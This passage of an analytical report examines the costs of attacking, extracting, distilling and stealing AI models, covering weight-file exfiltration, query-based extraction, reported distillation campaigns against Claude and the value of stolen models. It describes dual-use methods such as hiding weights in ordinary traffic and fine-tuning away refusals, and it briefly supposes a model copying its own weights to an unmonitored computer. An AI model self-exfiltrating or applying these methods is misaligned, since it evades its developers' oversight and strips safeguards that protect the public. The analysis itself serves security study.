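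This looks discouraging for robust models, but much of the result comes from assuming that the two kinds of mistake cost the same. Without that assumption, the break-even point is

> cₐ ÷ cₙ = (1 − p)z ÷ (p(A − z))

Even if the robust model in the example were only 90% accurate, it would be worth having as long as a successful attack cost more than 5.5 times as much as an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be far higher. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, whereas a criminal will move the money out of reach.

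The ratio is also high for the invented bank. Evasion lets through an extra 3,000 of its 5 million monthly payments, so p is 0.06%. If all mistakes cost the same, the bank should give up at most about 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. But suppose the robust model's extra mistakes are all false alarms, which cost $5 each in staff time and annoyance. Evasion costs the bank $1.2 million a month, as much as 240,000 false alarms, or 4.8% of all payments. Training costs would hardly matter, because many fraud models are so cheap to train that the bank could afford even a thousandfold increase.

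Raff and colleagues then rate how realistic each type of attack is against an average company, according to what the attacker knows:

| Attack | Little or partial knowledge of the model | Full knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or recovering its training data | Solvable by other means | Impractical |

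Raff and colleagues rate attacks that require full knowledge of the model as impractical, because an attacker would usually have to break into the company first and could then use a simpler attack. But these ratings rest on their judgement of how likely each attack is, not on measured rates. They set the probability of poisoning at about zero, so its expected cost is also about zero. The ratings also fit the Cylance case badly, since anyone could study that product at home without breaking into anything. Raff and colleagues accept that robust training was one of the few good defences in that case.

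They make exceptions for governments, which face hostile states; banks, where a successful attack pays well; and companies whose models many customers use. They also expect attacks on models to become more common as ordinary security improves, because criminals will turn to whatever is then easiest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that relying on machine learning for defence creates new dependencies, and that persistent attackers will exploit the compromises defenders make between accuracy and robustness.

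So the objection is probably right about a furniture shop that uses a model to forecast sales, but wrong about a bank's fraud model. For organisations in between, much depends on p, which few of them have measured. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand. If a bank checked 3,000 payments and found no evasion, it could be 95% confident that p was below about 0.1%. In the invented example, where p is 0.06%, that sample would contain about two cases on average, but about one time in six it would contain none. The bank would need to check about 5,000 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

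## How a model is copied, and what copying costs

A criminal who wants to practice evading a bank's fraud model needs a copy of it, as does a company that wants a rival's language model without paying to develop one. They can steal the file of weights, or send the model queries and build a substitute from its answers. The stolen file is a perfect copy and can be transferred over a fast network in hours, but the thief has to break in to get it. Anyone with an account can send queries, but the substitute usually has only some of the original's abilities.

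### Taking the file

The time it takes to transfer a weight file depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

> seconds = weights × bytes per weight × 8 ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 2.2 hours. Some models are larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026). K3 is an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal it, but it illustrates how large these files have become.

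| Model | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 25 million weights at 4 bytes | 100 megabytes | Under a second | 80 seconds |
| The insurer's model, 8 billion weights at 2 bytes | 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Large language model, 1 trillion weights at 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights at 1 byte | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 26 days |

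Researchers reported in January 2026 that a thief who is willing to pay to restore a model afterwards can compress its weights far more than is standard.

Transferring a model costs almost nothing. At $0.09 a gigabyte, a typical list price for moving data out of a commercial cloud, a terabyte costs about $90. If the $94 million model from the earlier example has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, its final training run cost about a million times as much as sending the file. A thief would spend nearly all of the money on reaching the file and getting it out unnoticed. That expense depends on the owner's security, and hardly at all on what the owner spent on training.

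Slowing outgoing traffic gives an owner time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits per second, copying out the trillion-weight model takes more than nine days. But a machine that serves customers has to send out responses. At about four bytes of text per token, a service that has generated 250 billion tokens has sent out a terabyte, about the size of the model, so a patient thief might be able to hide the weights in ordinary traffic.

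A speed limit does little to protect small models. A thief can copy the image classifier in 80 seconds even over the slow link. The secret part of the insurer's model may be just as small, because many organisations leave the public model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. An adapter for a model of that size may take up less than 100 megabytes, and a thief who has it can download the public model.

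A thief with the file can use every ability of the original model without the developer's monitoring. Running a terabyte of weights would take 13 of the H800 chips in the earlier example, which would cost $26 an hour to rent at $2 per chip. The thief can also fine-tune the model, but would have trouble building its successor because the file contains no training code, training data or notes on what failed.

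### Working out the weights from the answers

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or to build a substitute that behaves like it. Recovering the exact parameters is possible for simple models that return precise scores. A logistic regression, for instance, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p. An outsider can reverse the last step:

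> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker chose the inputs x and can see p, so each query gives one equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A fraud score with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models from real machine-learning services. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that read handwritten digits, and 1,485 queries to copy one that predicted people's incomes. At the $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged that year, 1,485 queries would have cost 74 cents. Their attacks needed many more queries when a service returned only a decision, without a confidence score.

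The method breaks down for large neural networks. These have billions of unknowns, and the many layers between input and output make the equations far harder to solve. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that one layer was still within reach. The last step in a language model turns an internal list of numbers, h, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

> scores = W × h

Here W is the final layer's table of weights. If the list h holds 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, at most 1,024 sets of scores can be independent, and any others an attacker collects are combinations of those. Carlini and colleagues learned the length of h by finding the point at which every new set of scores was a combination of earlier ones. The same calculation gave them W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

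"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. It also found the length of the vector that this layer takes as input in the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, h has 12,288 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the final layer has about 618 million of the model's 175 billion weights, or 0.35%. This layer only converts the result of the earlier layers' computation into words, so an attacker who copied it alone could not run GPT-3 and would get less than 0.35% of its usefulness.

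### Matching a model's behaviour

An attacker who can't recover a model's weights may settle for another model that produces similar outputs. The usual method is to gather inputs of roughly the right kind, send them to the target and train a new model on its outputs. In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service this way for about $30 in queries.

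In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025), Raj and colleagues tried to copy two diagnostic models, one for gallbladder cancer and one for COVID-19. They assumed that the thief had none of the original training scans and could make only a limited number of queries. Publicly available images were enough to train an effective copy. They improved the copy by also training it on images that they had never sent to the target, which required no further queries.

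In such a case, the thief mainly saves the cost of labels. In a made-up example, a diagnostic service charges $1 a scan, and a radiologist who earns $200 an hour takes five minutes to label one. Labels for 5,000 public scans would cost $5,000 from the service and about $83,000 from the radiologist. The service's labels would be worse, though, because they include its mistakes.

Whether copied mistakes matter depends on what the copy is for. A competitor wants accuracy, the share of answers that are right, while a criminal rehearsing an attack wants fidelity, the share of answers on which the copy and the original agree. If a fraud model is right on 90% of payments and a copy on 88%, they may agree on as many as 98% of payments or as few as 78%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. A copy that agrees on only 78% could be a decent product but still be a poor guide to which fraudulent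 payments the original would miss.

To copy a model this way, an attacker must be able to send it queries and read the results. A company that sells predictions has to give its customers that access. A model that only a hospital's own staff can query is much harder to copy from outside.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and can then use the teacher's probability for every possible next token. An outsider usually gets only the finished text, and trains the student to make that text more likely. In practice this means reducing

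> loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)

where each q is the probability that the student gives to one token of the teacher's answer, given the query and the tokens before it.

The distiller chooses the queries, so it can concentrate on coding, for example, and ignore poetry. In reinforcement learning, the teacher can also grade the student's attempts, replacing human graders, or write the tasks the student practises on.

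A teacher model's reasoning is especially useful for training a student. The final answer to a maths problem may be one number, while the steps that lead to it give the student hundreds of tokens to learn from. Some developers therefore hide these steps, and distillers then prompt the teacher to write out how it might have reached a finished answer. A student can learn from this explanation even if it doesn't match the steps the teacher actually took.

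### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with those of unrelated customers.

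DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric and to explain step by step how it could have arrived at a finished response. It also asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks was probably meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and saw the company switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

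Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with "high confidence". It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. But it released no logs or account records, so outsiders largely have to trust its attribution. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the announcement to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

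According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had found ways around its access restrictions. Lawfare notes that Google reported an attack on its Gemini models that used 100,000 queries.

Anthropic later reported a much larger campaign by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. According to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That peak is up to about 860 exchanges per account per day, while the accounts in the February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 each over the whole campaign.

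Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on its replies. If the allegation is true, people who thought they were talking only to one company's chatbot were also sending their messages, through a reseller, to a company in another country.

### What the queries would have cost

Nobody has published what the distillers paid, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and the teacher's owner charged $15 per million:

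| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Tokens | Cost at those prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 302 billion | $4.5 million |

The true sums could be several times higher, because a coding query may include a lot of existing code and model developers charge for that too. They could also be much lower if, as American officials say, the distillers bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, since a subscription has a fixed price up to a usage limit.

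Training on the answers is cheap by comparison. Kimi K3 is divided into 896 parts called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so roughly 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so one pass of such a model through MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would take about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations. At the utilisation and price in the earlier example, that comes to 7,300 GPU-hours, or about $15,000.

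These estimates leave out the cost of obtaining the student model. Distillation of this kind improves a model that can already write and reason, which the distiller has to train or download. The estimates also leave out the cost of staff to design the queries, discard bad answers and test the result.

The amount in DeepSeek's row is small enough to cast doubt on some of the larger claims about that company. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times the amount in the table. That comparison somewhat understates the value of the exchanges, because distilled text belongs in the later stages of training, where a small amount has a large effect. DeepSeek said it fine-tuned its reasoning model, R1, on about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 good ones would be a substantial addition to a set of that size. The exchanges could therefore have noticeably improved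 a DeepSeek model, but they could not have replaced its earlier training.

### The American government's case

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, took up the accusation in a memorandum in April 2026. In July he was more specific, accusing Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to develop Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

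The US government's fullest account of model copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described software that switched routes when a developer blocked one, and checks to detect whether a developer had deliberately made its model's answers worse. They also said that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

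| Company | When | Main American models named | Said to have improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o, among others | Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
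| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4 models | Its own models |

The central claim is that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models, "not a supplement" to it. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but not how good their models would have been without it. An executive at Moonshot has spoken of training on 20 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be 0.05% of that.

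Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Every Claude model on it is newer than the original R1 of January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but then the list explains little about the release that alarmed Washington. The agencies also count GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published it under a licence that lets anyone train on its output.

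The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek itself said that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, which are most of the expense at other developers. By the estimate above, though, the fees for DeepSeek's queries to Claude would have added very little to the $5.6 million. The larger omission is what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

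### The replies

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. Huang credited its performance to new designs, which Moonshot says make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Li reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who criticized the release of K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Ball had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his view is better evidence than Huang's denial.

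Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, answered Kratsios with a joke about dates. Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Xia wrote, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, which would be a Guinness world record. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes the exchange. (Li dates the release to 17 July.)

The dates rule out building K3 from Fable's answers, but not using those answers in the last stage of training. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, and the training pass in the example above would take less than eight hours on 1,000 chips. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. However, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites outside researchers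 who pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation and, in some cases, to K3's technical innovations.

The Chinese government answered the September advisory within a day. Its Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Distillation is common practice, as Anthropic itself had said in February, but that doesn't answer the charge of gaining access through fraudulent accounts, which neither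 ministry addressed in these statements.

### What distillation transfers

A student learns what the teacher's answers contain: how to lay out a solution, when to call a software tool, how to recover from an error in a program. It learns this only for the kinds of query the distiller sent. It doesn't get the teacher's weights or a description of how the teacher works. It also misses most of the teacher's knowledge of subjects the queries didn't cover.

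Kratsios made a similar point in the April memorandum. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, but their makers can sell them for less. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that companies that depend on distillation are vulnerable because developers are getting better at detecting it. MiniMax's rapid switch to the newest Claude model suggests another weakness. Distillation copies only what the teacher model could do when it was queried, so the distiller has to query newer models to keep up.

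Safeguards may not transfer either. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons, for example, but a distiller who asks only about code collects none of those refusals, so the student model learns to code without learning to refuse. A distilled model is not necessarily unsafe, because its developer could add some safeguards, but distilling the coding skill does not supply them.

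Outsiders can't easily tell how much a distillation campaign improved a model, as Just Security acknowledges. According to Just Security, the benefit probably varies with the ability being copied and the skill of the distiller. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would isolate the effect, but only the accused companies could run that test, and they have little reason to publish the results.

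The agencies want developers to reduce the benefit of distillation by subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the more capable distillers already check for altered answers.

### Is it theft?

Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise descriptions of distillation. A distiller asks a model questions and keeps the answers, often after paying for them. This does not require breaking into a network, and the weights stay with the model's owner. The *Washington Examiner*, however, wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models.

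The owner still has the teacher model whether someone copies its weight file or trains another model on its answers. The two methods differ in what the copier takes. A company keeps its weights secret, but it sells the model's answers to anyone with an account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both give customers the rights to the answers they receive but forbid using them to build competing models, so doing that is a breach of contract.

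American law offers several other legal theories, none of them tested on a case like this. According to Just Security, whether answers collected in bulk can be trade secrets is a novel question. Copyright is unpromising because American law does not protect text without a human author. A charge of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might fit better, since the distillers used fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions, but it would be difficult to enforce against people in China.

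American developers have also been accused of hypocrisy because they trained their models on text from across the internet, in many cases without permission and perhaps against the terms of the websites. Elon Musk, whose own company makes Grok, responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright holders can sue American companies in American courts. It bases its case for sanctions on national security, and expressly not on the developers' innocence. That argument may justify a government response, but it doesn't settle whether "theft" is the right word.

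The word "fraud" is easier to defend for the campaigns as Anthropic describes them, because it refers to how the companies got access. It would not cover a customer who opened an account honestly, paid the full price and trained a small model on the answers. That customer would have broken a contract and taken some business from the developer.

### Building and copying compared

The costs below come from the worked examples, several of which use invented figures. A frontier model's file is by far the cheapest thing to copy once the thief has reached it, and copying it gives the thief the most.

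| Route | Approximate cost | What the copier gets | What the copier still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | $94 million for the final run; perhaps $0.4 billion to $1 billion with the other research computing | The model, and the knowledge to build the next one | Staff, data and chips |
| Copy its weight file | About $90 to transfer a terabyte, plus the cost of breaking in | Every ability of the model, exactly | A program and about 13 chips to run it |
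| Distil selected abilities | About $400,000 for 13 million exchanges and one training pass | Some of the abilities, in a different model | A capable model to start from, and accounts that the developer does not block |
| Recover one layer of a language model | Under $20 for the two small models in 2024 | A fragment that does nothing by itself | All the other layers |
| Match a diagnostic model's behaviour | About $5,000 in queries, against $83,000 for a radiologist's labels | Similar answers, including many of the mistakes | Suitable scans and a model to train |
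| Solve for a simple model's weights | Under $1 | The exact model | An API that returns precise scores |

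## What a copied model is worth to the person who takes it

Once a thief has reached a frontier model's weight file, copying it costs about a millionth as much as the final training run. The theft may still not be worthwhile, because the thief has to break in first, may go to prison, and may gain little over the models anyone can download for free.

### When an attack pays

On average, an attack pays when

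> p × V > C + q × L

where p is the chance of success, V is the attacker's gain from a success, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the penalty. The attacker pays C whether or not the attack works. V has to be the gain over the attacker's best alternative, so if a free model would do the job almost as well, V is only the value of the difference.

The rule suits an attacker who can make many attempts, because good and bad luck then tend to cancel out. A small gang that a single failure would ruin may turn down an attack even if it would be profitable on average.

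Three examples with invented figures show how much depends on who is attacking:

| | Commercial rival | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A released frontier model | A bank's fraud model | An unreleased frontier model |
| Chance of success, p | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Gain, V | $40 million | $600,000 | $500 million |
| Cost of trying, C | $5 million | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Chance of getting caught, q | 50% | 5% | 50% |
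| Penalty, L | $1 billion | $1 million | $40 million |
| Expected gain, p × V | $12 million | $240,000 | $100 million |
| Expected cost, C + q × L | $505 million | $150,000 | $70 million |

Stealing the model would not pay for the rival, because the penalty, which includes damages, lost customers and the prosecution of its managers, outweighs the gain even if the theft is certain to succeed. But the theft would pay for a rival in a country where the owner's lawyers can do little, since it might expect to lose only $10 million if caught.

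The criminal group wants to test payments on a copy of the fraud model. In the earlier example, evasion cost the bank an extra $40,000 a day, so $600,000 is 15 days of extra fraud. Whether the attack makes money depends on how quickly the bank stops the evasion. If the bank takes three days, the group gains at most $120,000 and the attack loses money on average. The attack breaks even if the bank takes a little over nine days.

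Getting caught makes little difference to the state, which would still expect a net gain even if exposure were certain. The result depends much more on V, the model's value to the state, and the attack loses money on average if V is below $350 million. Nobody can check V, because stolen frontier models have no market price. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee guesses that other countries might pay $100 million or more for one, but doubts that the weights are worth much financially. If $100 million were all the state could gain, it would be spending $70 million for an average return of $20 million. The theft makes sense only if using the model is worth several times more to the state than selling it.

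### What the attacker gains

Banerjee's essay lists reasons to steal a frontier model. Banerjee describes it as hastily written, and it offers little evidence for its estimates, but it separates motives that other writers treat as one.

One reason to steal a model is to use it without its safeguards. A thief can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests, then use it for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development. Gekker and colleagues add that the thief could pass the altered model on to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves don't have the reputation, legal duties or customers that give a developer reasons to be careful.

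Running a private copy also keeps the thief's queries secret. An intelligence service might want to use a model to sort intercepted messages or look for flaws in another country's software without sending that material through an American company's API. With its own copy, it doesn't have to worry that the developer will notice what it is doing or cut off access during a crisis.

A thief may also want to study a model to learn how to fool it, as the criminal group does with the fraud model. A state might do the same with a language model that a rival government uses to process documents, looking for wording that would make the model leave something out. This requires the target's own model or a close imitation.

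A stolen model could also speed up the thief's own AI research. Anyone can buy access to a released model, but a developer may be using a better one in-house. Banerjee describes a hypothetical future OpenAI model that makes AI research go five times as fast, and argues that a country that stole it could overtake countries now ahead of it. The thief would also need enough chips to run the experiments the model proposed.

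Banerjee thinks a rival would learn little from the weights themselves beyond the model's design. The exception is a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because its answers might reveal trade secrets. A reader of the essay objected that current frontier models don't reveal how their developers trained them, and doubted that the information was in their training data. The reader is probably right about models sold to the public, since developers have a reason to keep trade secrets out of them. A company is more likely to include its own code in the training data when the model is for its own researchers.

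Some thieves would have motives other than money or power. An activist who thinks all models should be free might steal one to publish its weights. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing that it had robbed an American company would hurt it diplomatically. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, which could copy its own weights to a computer that its developer does not monitor. The decision rule is of little use in that case, because fines and prison do not threaten a model.

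### Why reselling a stolen model is a poor business

According to *CloakLM*, a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost" and so wipe out the owner's competitive advantage. But the competitor would still have to pay for the chips that answer each query. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, about 60% of its $4.5 billion in revenue.

The reseller would also have lawful competitors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on a common index of capability, at 60% of the price. Suppose the owner of a closed model charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $6 on running it, while a company hosting the best open-weight model charges $6. A reseller with the same running costs as the owner would make nothing at $6, and if it charged more, customers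 would be paying more for a stolen model than for a lawful one. It would need running costs well below the owner's to make much money.

Banerjee expects that a thief would struggle to compete with a model's owner by selling access to a stolen copy. A state such as Russia has fewer chips than OpenAI and would serve fewer customers, so each answer would cost it more. The business might work if the thief took an unreleased model that was better value than anything on sale. Banerjee assumes that the owner would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief, but an owner that had held the model back for safety reasons might be unwilling to release it.

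Selling access also makes the theft much easier to prove. If the developer has trained the model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase, as Warden suggested, it can test a suspicious new service by entering the passphrase. The thief might be able to remove the response by further training, but wouldn't know what to look for. A thief who keeps the model for private use avoids this test, because the developer can't query the model. So q in the decision rule depends partly on what the thief does after the theft.

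### The machines needed to run it

Kimi K3 shows roughly what it takes to run a very large model. A user's write-up on Moonshot AI's download page reports that the weight file is 1.56 terabytes, because the released version stores most weights in about half a byte each. The smallest suitable Nvidia set-up is eight B300 chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. The spare memory holds the text the model is working on. Eight of the older B200 chips have slightly too little memory, so the model would need 16 of them.

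Another user, in *Will there be an official system requirements report?*, puts the minimum at 35 H100 chips, which would cost $875,000 to $1.4 million. This estimate assumes one byte per weight, so it is probably too high. Even so, at the $2 per chip per hour used in earlier examples, someone could rent all 35 for a day for less than $1,700. A hobbyist couldn't run the model on a gaming computer, but a criminal group could easily afford to rent the chips for a week.

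Serving thousands of users is harder because it takes many such groups of chips, fast connections between them and software to share out the work. Software can also make a large difference to speed. In one test in the write-up, K3 produced 118 tokens a second for each user when running alone and 370 with a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens for the large model to check. Moonshot's users can download a helper for K3. A thief who took only the main weights of a closed model would have to build a helper, and would have no access to the engineers who know why the system crashes.

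States differ greatly in how much computing capacity they have to run a stolen model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is ample for serving a few thousand intelligence analysts, but it would seriously limit a state that wanted to offer the model to its whole economy or train the next one.

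The hardware barrier may also be rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running frontier models was increasing 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were getting bigger and doing more reasoning before they answered.

### How fast a stolen model ages

A file of weights doesn't wear out, but it loses value as better models appear. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured this effect with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. It followed 62 frontier models, meaning those in the top tenth for capability when they arrived. Starting four weeks after launch, the typical model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks and 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths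 of the lost share.

A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation. A spy agency that stole a model to translate intercepted messages might therefore be satisfied with it for years, whereas one that wanted the best available model for programming would soon need to steal another. Banerjee suspects that a thief may get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but wouldn't be surprised if the thief got many.

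These figures overstate how fast a model loses value in dollars, because OpenRouter's revenue rose about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year. As a result, a model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before. But OpenRouter grew faster than the industry. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if it had grown only as fast as the largest developers, a model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% over the year, halving roughly every six months. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch models. A large company that has built its systems around one model would probably switch more slowly.

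If the monthly gain from a stolen model starts at m on the day of the model's release and halves every h months, a thief who starts using it after d months gains a total of

> V = m × (h ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−d/h)

Suppose a copied model is worth $5 million a month to a thief when the original is released, and that this gain halves every six months. A thief who begins using it on release day gains about $43 million in all, close to the figure for the commercial rival above, while one who begins six months later gains $22 million. If the gain halves every 12 weeks instead, the totals are $20 million and $4 million. Delaying a theft therefore helps the owner even if the thief eventually succeeds.

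The falling cost of training an equivalent model is another measure of how quickly a copied model ages. RAND's work on research know-how cites a finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching the earlier $94 million training run would cost about $33 million a year later. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the computing needed to catch up with an existing model halves every two months, which would cut the cost to about $1.5 million after a year. This faster rate comes from combining trends at different levels of capability, using weights that the paper's author chose subjectively. Some of the models that caught up with so little computing may also have been trained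 on the outputs of the models they matched, so a developer working alone might not progress as quickly.

Estimates of how fast the price of using a model falls are closer together. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and that better methods accounted for about a threefold fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for the part due to better methods on one set of science questions. Zhang and colleagues found that prices for a given quality fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Their method allowed for differences in speed and other features and gave popular models more weight, which may explain their lower figure. By any of these estimates, a thief who stole a model to avoid paying for access would save far less in the second year than in the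 first.

As a copied model ages, the threat it poses to its developer's business shrinks more than the threat it poses to the public. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

### Free substitutes

The best open-weight models are now so close to the frontier that much of the reason for stealing a released model is gone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

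Other general measures produce similar estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models could complete. The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that used photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

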